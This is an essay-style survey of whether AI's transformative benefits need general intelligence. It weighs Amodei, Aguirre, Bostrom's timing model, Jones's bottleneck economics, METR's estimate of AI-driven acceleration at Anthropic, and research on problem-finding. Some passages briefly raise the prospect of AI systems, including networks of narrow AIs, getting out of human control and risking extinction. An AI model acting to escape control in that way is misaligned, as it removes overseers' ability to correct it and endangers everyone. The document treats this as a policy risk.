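# Whether the transformative benefits of AI require general intelligence

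## The dispute and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) already does some well-defined scientific jobs, such as predicting the shape of a protein, better than any person. Many of the people who build it also expect it to cure most diseases, provide clean energy and achieve decades of scientific progress in a few years. They and their critics disagree about what kind of AI these benefits require. Some hold that they require general intelligence, meaning a single system that can handle most of the intellectual work people do. Others think that people with good specialised tools can get all or nearly all of the same benefits. The question matters for policy because many researchers regard general systems as more dangerous. If society could get these benefits without general systems, it would have a reason to delay building them or not build them at all.

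The best-known case for generality is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic. He pictures AI as "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do", including designing experiments, running them through lab robots or human staff, and inventing new ways of measuring things. He thinks biologists are wrong to see AI as a way of analysing their data. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. Very few researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often years later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could edit genes with it. Amodei infers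 that scientists who were smarter and better at making connections could make hundreds more such discoveries. He guesses that powerful AI could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold and so fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wants governments to block that kind of system. He responds to the idea of a virtual biologist in the chapter *Engineering the future*, writing that "we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist – we have those!" In medicine, he would likewise give biologists, chemists and medical researchers powerful tools and let them work. He concedes that curing all diseases will take longer this way, and calls this "a real cost." Amodei also assumes that human biologists would get there, since his yardstick is the progress they would have made over the next 50 to 100 years. The dispute therefore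 narrows to how long it would take and what risks are worth running to shorten the wait.

### Narrow, bounded, general, agentic

A *narrow tool* does one task or one family of tasks. The usual example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. *General intelligence* is the ability of one system to do most of the intellectual tasks people do, including unfamiliar ones, and humans are the uncontested example. Most writers call an artificial version AGI, though they disagree about how capable it must be. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, another chapter of his essay, Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for a system that matches top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, and remarks that no human meets that standard. He uses "superintelligence" for anything beyond it.

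A *bounded tool* delivers a specified result with limited resources in limited time, and pursues no open-ended goal. The idea comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which describes advanced AI as a collection of services that work this way. A bounded tool need not be narrow. For example, a language model that translates one document and stops is a bounded tool, even though the same model can also write code and answer medical questions.

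An *agent* plans and acts over many steps towards a goal. At least among modest systems, some have agency without generality, and others have generality without agency. Aguirre's examples are a bot that bids in auctions, which is autonomous but not general, and a small language model, which can discuss any topic but doesn't act on its own. But he expects it to be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent.

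Both positions are more complicated than their slogans suggest. Amodei dislikes the term AGI and instead writes about "powerful AI", which he defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, running in millions of copies, and thinking at 10 to 100 times human speed. This definition combines generality, agency, number and speed, and it is not obvious which of them his forecast depends on. Aguirre's "Tool AI" combines narrow systems with general-purpose ones at about the level of an average person, under guaranteed human control. He objects to combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, but not to generality by itself.

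"Transformative" needs the same care. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explained how the funder Open Philanthropy used the word, and gave two definitions. The rough one goes by effects: transformative AI brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The detailed one accepts any of these:

- AI that can fulfil all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition;
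- AI that can do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016;
- a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives such a transition itself.

If the clause about scientists defines the term, the dispute is settled by definition, because a tool that leaves a person to choose the question fails the test. Karnofsky did not intend this. He chose the term to be more inclusive than AGI, and one of his examples is AI that speeds up a few highly important areas of science but remains limited elsewhere. He included "unaided" to distinguish such AI clearly from the systems of 2016, and he thought human scientists working alongside it might make even faster progress. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also interprets the term as allowing for transformative effects without human-level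 cognitive abilities. Only the definition by effects leaves the question about benefits open to investigation. For a single field, a workable threshold is a tenfold increase in the rate of progress, which is about what Amodei predicts for biology.

### The argument in steps

Without its examples, the case for generality runs like this:

- The benefit needs some ability X.
- Narrow tools lack X.
- People, even with narrow tools, cannot supply X well enough or fast enough.
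- So the benefit needs general AI.

Its defenders have offered several candidates for X: choosing which problem to work on, combining knowledge from distant fields, noticing an anomalous result, designing experiments, and handling the many kinds of task that rarely come up. In Amodei's essay, X is mostly the ability to connect things that somebody already knows.

A critic can deny that the benefit needs X at all. AlphaFold is the natural example, since it solved an important problem much better than decades of careful physics modelling had, yet can do nothing else. Amodei accepts the example as a proof of principle, "albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain". Karnofsky's case of AI that transforms a few areas of science is another example.

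Another reply accepts that each tool lacks X but denies that the tools lack it together. Karl von Wendt makes this reply in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He points out that cars cannot fly and planes are no use for getting to the supermarket, yet a world built from such specialised machines would look magical to someone from the 17th century. He argues that many narrow AIs, interacting with each other and with humans, could similarly achieve almost anything for us, including new inventions. He also admits that such a network might become something like an AGI and get out of control. If it did, his safety case would fail, and so would his reply, because the benefits would then have come from a general intelligence made up of narrow AIs.

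Aguirre's "we have those" is an objection to the premise about people, as are most replies in this debate. A short exchange under *Too soon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes this objection further. A commenter who works on ageing called AGI "a necessity" and put the chance that anyone now alive reaches 200 without it at roughly zero. Another asked what AGI could do that specialised tools and skilled researchers could not. A third guessed that without AGI nobody would know the right questions to ask, or which specialised AIs to create. The second commenter replied that a system about as intelligent as a human would, by definition, be not much better than humans at finding questions, and that a much more intelligent one might be, but at greater risk.

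That answer reveals a premise missing from the list, that general AI would supply X better than people do. The answer is good against a single machine of human ability but weaker against what Amodei describes, because a million tireless researchers can find more good questions than a thousand can, even if none of them is a genius. How much weaker depends on whether good questions come from many capable people looking or from rare insight and slow experiments, and nobody in the exchange offered evidence on that.

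A reader who agreed with von Wendt compared general AI to stem cells. Stem cells can turn into any tissue and are especially prone to become cancerous, so an adult keeps only about 200,000 of them among more than 30 trillion cells, nearly all of which do one narrow job. The analogy suggests that narrow AI may be safer, but also that it depends on something general to produce it, since every specialised cell descends from a stem cell. The third commenter on LessWrong had the same worry. In von Wendt's scheme, humans are the general intelligence that produces the specialised systems.

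Even if every premise is true, together they show only that the benefit requires a system with X, not that it requires full general intelligence. There are many possible designs between a protein predictor and a full general intelligence. For example, Aguirre suggests spending half of a computing budget on training a general model and the other half on making it superhuman in a few areas.

### Impossible, slower or dearer

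Saying that a benefit "needs" general AI can mean that the benefit is impossible without it, would come later without it, or would cost more without it. People move between these claims without noticing, and different evidence bears on each.

The ageing researcher's claim is about speed. It seems to be about impossibility because it sets a deadline, the lifetime of people now alive, and anything slow enough is impossible by a deadline. Von Wendt comes closer to claiming impossibility without a deadline. He thinks it very likely that a superintelligence could do many things that no network of narrow AIs could, and he is willing to forgo them, but he denies that they include cures for most diseases or self-driving cars. One transformative benefit from narrow tools alone would refute the claim that all such benefits require general intelligence, but not the claim that some particular cure does.

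Amodei's forecast is about speed throughout, and Aguirre accepts that much. Testing it would require comparing rates of progress with general AI and with tools, and much of what slows biology would slow both. Amodei himself notes that cells and animals grow at their own pace, good data are scarce, and clinical trials take years. For these reasons, he is very sceptical that even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could deliver a century of progress in one year.

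On cost, von Wendt concedes that building all the specialised systems may be harder and more expensive than building one superintelligence that makes every further improvement itself. A single narrow tool can be very cheap. Aguirre notes that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4, OpenAI's general language model of 2023. The expense comes from needing many tools, and people to decide which ones. Of the three claims, the one about cost is the weakest reason to accept a large risk, since a rich society can choose to pay more.

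### The cost of delay

If the benefits would still arrive without general intelligence, but more slowly, the dispute depends on how much the delay matters. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the most developed argument that it matters a great deal. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could bring cures for all diseases and therapies that reverse ageing. He rejects the comparison of building it to Russian roulette and instead compares it to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease, because the patient is also at risk without the operation.

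His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

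that is, whenever *x* is below about 97%. Much of this comes from the 1,400. If success added only 20 years, the same sum would put the limit at one third. Bostrom goes on to let safety research reduce the risk over time, and then some waiting usually pays, though the best delay is typically a single-digit number of years unless the initial risk is very high and safety work slow.

The figure of 40 years for remaining life expectancy assumes that medicine stays roughly where it is now. If researchers with good narrow AI tools could raise it to 700 years, the tolerable risk would fall from 97% to 50%. Bostrom grants that a medical breakthrough, possibly from AI short of AGI, could delay the best launch date considerably. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years. But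 he does not expect large reductions in mortality to come quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. He also finds that even a sudden collapse in death rates lengthens the best pause only modestly if one discounts future years of life at 3% a year. At 1.5% the best pauses are longer, especially where the risk from AI stays high.

Aguirre has two replies to concerns about the harm of delay. First, new cures would be of little use if instability driven by AI ended in global conflict or social collapse. Second, waiting is the safer mistake, because humanity may lose everything if it rushes, whereas if it waits until it can build AGI safely, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". But "almost everyone" excludes the people who die during the wait, about 62 million a year by Bostrom's figure. The second reply therefore offers very little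 to someone who is old or gravely ill. It is strong only if future generations count, and Bostrom deliberately leaves them out. In the version of his paper that he posted online for discussion, he warns that a judgment about the best timeline would have to consider other important factors.

Häggström criticizes that omission in *Full speed ahead!*, a response to Bostrom and to a later essay by Amodei. He adds that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and asks for agreement from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone takes such a step. *Too soon*, written shortly after the author's mother died of meningitis, expresses sympathy for both sides. In its account, going faster might save more lives but risks the extinction of all life on Earth, while going slower sacrifices millions of people but protects the trillions who might yet be born.

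None of these calculations needs to include every daily death, however, because a delay adds only the deaths that general AI would have prevented and that people with tools fail to prevent in the meantime. The delays under discussion are now long enough for the difference between the two totals to matter. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 that superintelligence be delayed until 2040. The harm from such a delay depends heavily on how much medicine and science could achieve by then with the tools the proposal would still allow.

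## How much progress partial automation of research can yield

If AI takes over some of the tasks in a field of research and people keep the rest, the field's speedup depends partly on how good the AI is, but more on how much work is left for people. A computer engineer and an economist each published a version of this point in 1967, and economists now use it to estimate what AI could do for science.

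### Amdahl's law and Baumol's cost disease

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. If a fraction *p* of the running time goes on the part that improves, and that part becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*).

Suppose a program runs for 100 minutes and spends 90 of them on a step that engineers can speed up. Making that step 10 times faster cuts the total to 19 minutes, so the program runs about 5 times faster. Making it a million times faster cuts the total to just over 10 minutes. No further work on that step can get the total below 10 minutes, because the rest of the program still takes that long.

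The economist William Baumol observed that when productivity rises in one industry, wages rise there, and other employers have to pay more too or lose their workers. Employers whose own productivity hasn't risen must then raise their prices, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, illustrated it with corn and restaurants. One combine harvester can bring in millions of pounds of corn in a day, so corn is cheap. A restaurant still needs cooks and waiters, much as it did 50 years ago, and people now spend far more on eating out than on computers. Over about the same period, the computation a dollar buys has grown by a factor of around 10^17, while the productivity of the whole economy has roughly tripled.

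As the rest improves, the part that nobody improves comes to take up most of a program's running time or most of an economy's spending.

### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the same idea to science. He treats research as a large set of tasks, such as defining a question, collecting data or testing a compound, and each task has its own output. The rate of progress depends on an average of these outputs called a *generalised mean*. For *n* tasks with outputs *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, it is

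((*r*₁^θ + … + *r*ₙ^θ) / *n*)^(1/θ).

The parameter θ (theta) sets how strongly the weakest tasks limit total output. For two tasks with outputs of 1 and 100, the formula gives their average, 50.5, at θ = 1. Near θ = 0 it gives the geometric mean, 10, and at θ = −1 the harmonic mean, just under 2. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the smaller number, 1. Jones assumes that θ is negative in research. At θ = −1, even if the second task's output were infinite, the result would be only 2.

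He then asks what would happen if machines became infinitely good at every task they perform. Let *s* be machines' share of research spending, and let ρ (rho) be the fraction of present human tasks still left to people. With a fixed budget, progress speeds up at most by a factor of

(ρ(1 − *s*))^((1 − θ)/θ).

The quantity ρ(1 − *s*) is the share of today's spending that pays for work people would still be doing. Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in official figures for the United States and other rich countries, so Jones usually takes *s* to be one third. His main example has θ = −1, which makes the exponent −2. If machines become infinitely good at what they already do but take over nothing new, ρ is 1 and progress becomes (2/3)^−2 = 2.25 times as fast. If they also take over 25% of the human tasks, the limit is 4 times today's rate, rising to 9 times at 50% and 225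 times at 90%. Jones defines transformative AI as a tenfold gain, which requires machines to take over about 53% of the human tasks.

The exponent of −2 can be understood as the product of two gains. When the third of the work done by machines becomes free and instant, progress becomes 1.5 times faster, by the same arithmetic as Amdahl's law. The laboratory can also spend the money it saves on people, which puts 1.5 times as much labour on the remaining tasks. Together, the two gains make progress 2.25 times faster.

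These limits apply to the initial speed-up. In many fields, each advance also makes the next one harder to find, and Jones cites evidence of this for computer chips and the economy as a whole. A burst of AI capability would therefore raise the rate of progress more in the short run than in the long run.

These figures are also too optimistic because they count microscopes, particle accelerators and laboratory buildings as "machines", and AI will not make a building infinitely productive. If AI performs only half of the machine tasks and takes over no human tasks, the limit falls from 2.25 to 1.44. The same correction matters more when AI takes over a lot of human work. If equipment that AI cannot improve still accounts for a sixth of today's spending, the limit at 90% automation falls from 225 to about 18, and a tenfold gain requires AI to take over about 78% of the human tasks.

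### Breadth and depth

Machines will never be infinitely good, so the gain depends on both how many tasks they take over and how well they do them, and more of one can partly make up for less of the other. In Jones's main example, AI that takes over 60% of the human tasks gives a tenfold gain if machines also become about 100 times more productive. If it takes over 80%, they need to become only about 10 times more productive. If it takes over less than about half, no improvement in quality is enough for a tenfold gain. Even full automation has a modest effect if quality doesn't improve. If machines perform half of all research tasks today and take over the other half at their present average quality, progress becomes only 2.25 times faster.

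This weakens the case for general intelligence in one respect. If Jones's numbers are roughly right, a tenfold gain does not require an AI that does everything a scientist does. People could keep nearly half of their present tasks, including those hardest to automate. But that half is measured by what laboratories spend on people, so an expensive stage such as a clinical trial counts for much more than a cheap one. Anyone hoping for a hundredfold gain also has a much stronger reason to want the remaining tasks automated, because the limit on the gain rises steeply as the last tasks are automated.

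The equations are the same whether one system or many do the automated tasks. They assign each task its own figure for machine productivity, so a thousand narrow tools that covered 60% of the work would count the same as a general system that covered it. Jones said in his talk that the most successful AI tools for discovery so far are specialised ones, such as AlphaFold and DeepMind's GNoME, which proposes new materials.

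However, the model leaves out the cost of passing work between tools and people. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) argues that this cost matters and presents a theory in which AI is most useful when it can carry out several neighbouring steps in a row. The paper also finds evidence that AI does less of a job when the steps suited to it are scattered among others. Automating 60% of the work in scattered pieces may therefore yield less than automating 60% in one unbroken run. This favours a system that can do whole stretches of a project, although a well-built pipeline of narrow tools could do the same for a stretch that researchers repeat often.

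The same limits apply to general AI. Jones concludes that, at θ = −1, Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would not bring a tenfold gain to a field where more than half of the human research tasks cannot be done on a computer. He expects enormous gains in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and perhaps modest ones in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. So in an experimental field, a general system must be both cleverer than a set of tools and able to take over tasks that the tools cannot.

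### How strong the bottlenecks are

These results depend heavily on θ. The table applies Jones's formula at three values of θ, again assuming that machines account for one third of spending and are infinitely good at their tasks.

| Share of human tasks automated | θ = −1/2 | θ = −1 | θ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 times | 2.25 times | 1.8 times |
| 25% | 8 times | 4 times | 2.8 times |
| 50% | 27 times | 9 times | 5.2 times |
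| 90% | 3,375 times | 225 times | 58 times |
| Share needed for a tenfold gain | 30% | 53% | 68% |

Weaker bottlenecks strengthen the case for narrow tools, because excellent tools for less than a third of the work might then be enough for a tenfold gain. Stronger bottlenecks make it harder for a few good tools to deliver that gain, which favors breadth. A critic who answers Amodei by stressing how severe the bottlenecks in science are therefore also weakens the case for narrow tools.

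Jones's preferred value of θ comes from a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They fitted a similar formula to hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found that θ was negative in all of them and about −1 in the typical one. But they estimated it from differences between the people who contributed to the research, not between machines. Jones acknowledges this in a footnote and says the same analytic principles apply.

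That may be right, but machines differ from teams of people in ways that could matter. Researchers differ from one another far less than a computer differs from a person with a pencil, so the study had to estimate θ from a fairly narrow range, and applying it to a thousandfold improvement is a long extrapolation. People also choose their collaborators, whereas a laboratory can buy a machine for a single task. The value of θ for teams could therefore understate or overstate the progress from machines. Jones suggests measuring θ for machines directly, by varying how well the separate tasks in an AI benchmark are done and observing the effect on the final result.

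He also argues from experience. Inverting the matrix for a single large statistical analysis by hand would take him his whole life, and his computer does it in a minute. Telescopes and microscopes improved on the naked eye by nearly as much. Yet economics did not advance ten times faster after statistical software arrived, and AlphaFold has not made drug discovery ten times faster. This is good evidence that θ is below zero, since at zero or above there would be no limit to how much such a tool could speed up a field. It is much weaker evidence of how far below zero θ is. An infinitely good tool for work that takes 10% of a field's budget would speed the field up by 23% at θ = −1 and by 37% at θ = −1/2, and nobody measures progress in economics well enough to tell those apart.

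Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, argues from newer evidence that bottlenecks are weaker, at least inside an AI company. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If the other half were a strict bottleneck, researchers could use at most twice as much code as before, and would have had no reason to write eight times as much.

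Economists would describe this with an *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. An elasticity of 0.5 is the same as θ = −1. Kwa calculates that at an elasticity of 0.3, AI would have to make coding 114 times faster and researchers would spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which he finds implausible. At 0.5, coding would have to be 23 times faster and would take 17% of their time. He concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5, which puts Jones's preferred value at the pessimistic end of the range.

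The weak point is the measure of code, because Kwa roughly estimates from an earlier trial that AI-assisted code takes about 1.8 times as many lines to do the same thing. Correcting for this reduces the increase to 4.4 times. His equations then allow an elasticity of 0.3 if coding became about 20 times faster and took up 11% of researchers' time, and those conditions are much harder to rule out. Researchers may also be writing code that is barely useful, because writing it has become easy and fun. Even a 4.4-fold increase is too large for a strict bottleneck, but it doesn't settle whether θ is nearer to −1 or −2. Kwa also notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

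### People who move to the remaining tasks

Half of the gain in Jones's main example comes from putting more labour into the tasks that machines cannot do. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, examine this shift of labour within one person's work. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, and from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer about products that are ruined if any one part fails. In such a model, output depends on the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. A worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the time saved on the others and does them better.

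Suppose a project succeeds only if ten tasks all go right, and a researcher has a 90% chance of getting each one right. The project then has about a 35% chance of success. If tools do five of the tasks perfectly, the chance rises to 59%. If the researcher also has twice as long for each of the other five, and this raises the chance of getting each one right to 95%, the project's chance of success rises to 77%. But if the tools get each of their tasks right only 80% of the time, it falls to about 25%, which is worse than having no tools, even though the researcher is doing better work. Jones makes a related point about language models, that getting 2% of the work wrong can ruin a research project, even though 98% is an excellent exam score.

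Gans and Goldfarb conclude that counting the tasks AI can do and adding up the effects is misleading, because automating one task changes the value of automating the others. They apply this to jobs, arguing that simple counts overstate how many workers AI will displace. For research, it means that a simple count may understate what a scientist can achieve with reliable tools for half the work, or overstate it if the tools are unreliable.

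Jones assumes that researchers are equally productive at every human task and that a laboratory can hire more of them at the going wage. These assumptions are harder to meet across a whole field. Somebody who has spent 20 years modelling molecules cannot simply move to running trials, and extra money for scarce specialists may just raise their pay. If no extra labour reached the remaining tasks, only the part of the gain that resembles Amdahl's law would remain. The limits at θ = −1 would then be 1.5 times with no further automation, 3 times if machines took over 50% of the human tasks, and 15 times if they took over 90%. A tenfold gain would require them to take over 85%. The true limits presumably lie between these and the ones that follow from Jones's assumptions, depending on how quickly people can retrain. A general AI would have an advantage if it could work on whichever task was the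 bottleneck, as long as that task did not need hands or a laboratory.

### From one field to the whole economy

Jones's limits apply to one field at a time, and a tenfold gain in one field does not produce a tenfold gain in living standards. The slow fields limit the overall gain, as restaurants and schools do in Baumol's account. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck". He suggests that health works the same way, because a person whose heart disease has been cured can still die of cancer or develop dementia. A few highly effective tools could therefore transform the treatment of a few diseases without adding much to the average lifespan.

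In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti first estimate how much past automation contributed to American productivity growth. If machines had kept improving at their historical rate but had performed only the tasks they already did in 1950, they estimate that essentially all the growth in private business productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. This is the most striking historical support for breadth over depth, because it suggests that better machines mattered a great deal, but mainly because people kept finding new tasks for them.

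They then project the model forward, with machines gradually taking over the production of ideas as well as goods. Growth accelerates for at least the next 75 years, but slowly. Output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. They try three assumptions about the far future, including one in which machines eventually do everything and growth explodes, and another in which people keep a few tasks forever. The three paths are very similar for the first 75 years.

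These figures are weak evidence against fast progress. Jones and Tonetti describe them as very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry's work machines had taken over. More importantly, they calibrated the model to past automation, so it assumes AI will spread through the economy much as earlier machines did. Somebody who expects AI to take over half of research within five years rejects that assumption, so the projection can't show whether they are right.

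Several economists expect more, or at least think it possible. Jones and Tonetti list work by Philip Trammell, Anton Korinek, Tom Davidson and others that raises the possibility of explosive growth once AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. They reason that the number of human researchers grows slowly, but an economy can turn extra output into more machines. If machines do the research, more output pays for more research, which raises output again. A bottleneck limits this growth only as long as it needs people, and AI may be able to remove the bottleneck. For example, in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), the data that firms collect make machines better at tasks they already do and extend the range of tasks they can do. This leads to explosive growth once the economy also accumulates capital. Benjamin Jones himself sees reason for optimism because AI is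 a technology for thinking, so it may improve services such as medical diagnosis and legal work, which earlier machines hardly touched.

This is a serious objection to treating today's bottlenecks as permanent. But it supports the case for general AI, or something with equally wide coverage, more than the case for a partial set of tools, because the strongest form of the explosion requires machines to replace people almost everywhere. Even in the model of Farboodi and colleagues, the share of tasks left to labour shrinks only slowly in the long run.

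A gain much smaller than tenfold could still have large effects over time. Benjamin Jones points out that if AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, living standards in 150 years would be about 50 times today's, rather than about 15 times at the old rate. Growth would be less than 1.5 times as fast, which is possible in his model with very little new automation. That could well count as transformative under Karnofsky's rough definition, which is based on eventual effects, but it would come too late to help people who are old now.

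In his 2026 essay *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones also warns that breaking a single weak link may be enough to cause great harm, even though large benefits require improving nearly all of them. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help somebody attack the financial system. Narrow tools can therefore cause widespread harm even if their benefits are limited, which weakens the case for recommending them mainly because they are safe.

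### Acceleration at Anthropic

The closest thing to a measurement of partial automation comes from AI research itself. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The central estimate, from an index that combines many benchmarks, is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

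A doubling is well within Jones's limits. At θ = −1, an AI that was perfect at tasks making up 29% of a field's spending would produce one. A doubling also exceeds the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted for the year, as reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

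The doubling in the pace of AI progress may reflect a much larger increase in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026) estimates this increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capabilities depend on better methods and on the computing power used to train it. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times faster to double the overall pace. Better methods in turn come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and combine as a geometric mean, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks the true figure may now be about ten, because the easy improvements are made first.

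But the geometric mean assumes θ = 0. With θ = −1 and equal weights, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the rate at which methods improve, unless they also had more computing power for their experiments. So if methods are improving nearly three times faster, either the bottleneck is weaker than Jones's typical value implies or extra computing power contributed to the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that extra computing power contributed, because a company has a strong incentive to give more of it to researchers who become more productive, and that counting this increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. METR is confident that faster growth in *training* compute does not explain the result, but this does not rule out an increase in computing power for experiments. Outsiders cannot easily resolve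 this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks.

The result shows that AI can roughly double the pace of a field while people still do a good part of the work. In April 2026, when Anthropic still put the speed-up at well short of double, AI was mostly helping people carry out research they had already decided to do. Kwa quotes the company's statement at the time that the gain was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". The doubling is better evidence about AI research than about medicine, because Anthropic's experiments run on computers and its progress is unusually easy to score. It also doesn't show what narrow tools can do, because the company's researchers are using broad language models.

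## Choosing and framing research problems

In April 2026, Anthropic's researchers were still choosing the projects that AI helped them carry out. Many people think there is a deep reason for this. They argue that a solver needs somebody to have already stated the problem's variables, goal and test of success, and that stating these takes a general understanding of the world that no narrow tool has.

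Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld gave the classic version of this view in *The Evolution of Physics* (1938): "The formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution." They thought the solution may need only mathematical or experimental skill, but raising a new question takes creative imagination.

Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, make the claim more precise. They write an ordinary task for an AI system as

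*Q* = (*P*, *R*, *G*, *T*, *V*),

where *P* is the problem, *R* the way of representing it, *G* the goal, *T* the available tools and *V* the evaluator, which decides whether an answer is acceptable. A system can search very cleverly within these five and still fail because one of them is wrong. If the representation leaves out the variable that matters, no amount of searching will turn it up. If the evaluator rewards the wrong thing, a better search just finds more of the wrong thing.

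AlphaFold took on a problem that biologists had already framed. They had wanted for decades to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and they had built a public archive of known structures. Since 1994, a contest called CASP had also scored predictions against structures that laboratories had worked out but not yet published.

Stating a problem precisely doesn't help if the problem is dull. The mathematician Lauren Williams told The Washington Post (2026) that a geologist could ask for the average colour of a rock on Earth, but that this probably isn't an interesting question.

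### Whether finding problems is a separate ability

The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi tried to measure how people find problems, using artists instead of scientists. In the study behind their book *The Creative Vision* (1976), 31 art students each chose from 27 objects on a table, arranged them and drew a still life with no assigned theme. Some picked a few objects and started drawing, while others handled many, examined them closely and kept changing the arrangement after they had started to draw. Art experts tended to rate the second group's drawings as more original, and several years later that group had, on the whole, done better as artists.

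The sample was small, the correlations were moderate, and drawing a still life is very different from doing science. The study is decent evidence that people look for problems in different ways and that the difference matters. It doesn't show that finding a problem takes a different kind of thinking from solving one.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, denied that choosing research problems requires general intelligence. In *Scientific Discovery* (1987), Simon, Pat Langley and two colleagues argued that finding a problem is itself a problem, which a program can attack by searching. The program needs a stock of candidate problems, ways of making new ones from old ones, and rules for judging which look promising.

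Douglas Lenat's program AM already worked roughly like this in the 1970s. It started with about 100 elementary mathematical concepts and some 250 rules of thumb, many of them about what makes a concept interesting. One rule was to look at extreme cases. AM looked for numbers with very few divisors and found the primes without being told to look for them.

But AM soon stopped producing good ideas. Lenat and John Seely Brown later explained that much of its success came from the programming language Lisp, in which a small change to a short definition often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. This stopped being true as the definitions grew longer. BACON, a program by Simon's own group, had a similar limitation. It rediscovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion, but from a table in which people had already put the two quantities that mattered. Simon was right that even a very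 narrow program can search for problems, but his examples don't show where a program would get its criteria for what is interesting if no programmer had written them in.

### How a narrow tool can suggest a question

A pattern in data can suggest a question that nobody had thought to ask. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) presents a procedure for finding such questions and applies it to judges' decisions about whether to jail defendants before trial.

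1. They trained a model to predict each judge's decision. A version that used only the pixels of the defendant's mug shot accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation that any of their models could predict. Between the top and bottom quarters of defendants, as ranked by this version, detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points.
2. They checked whether the model had merely rediscovered something familiar. Controlling for age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial traits that psychologists had studied barely reduced its predictive power. Neither did controlling for the guesses of people paid to predict the judges' decisions.
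3. To find out what the model was responding to, they used a second algorithm to alter a mug shot step by step until the predicted chance of detention rose or fell as far as possible. This gave pairs of artificial faces that differed in little else.
4. They showed the pairs to online workers, who guessed which face had the higher predicted risk and learned after each guess whether they were right. Accuracy rose from slightly better than chance to nearly 70%. The workers then described the difference in words, and many gave the same description.
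5. Other workers rated real mug shots for the feature, and the ratings matched the model's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan then made new pairs that held this feature constant, and the workers named a second one.

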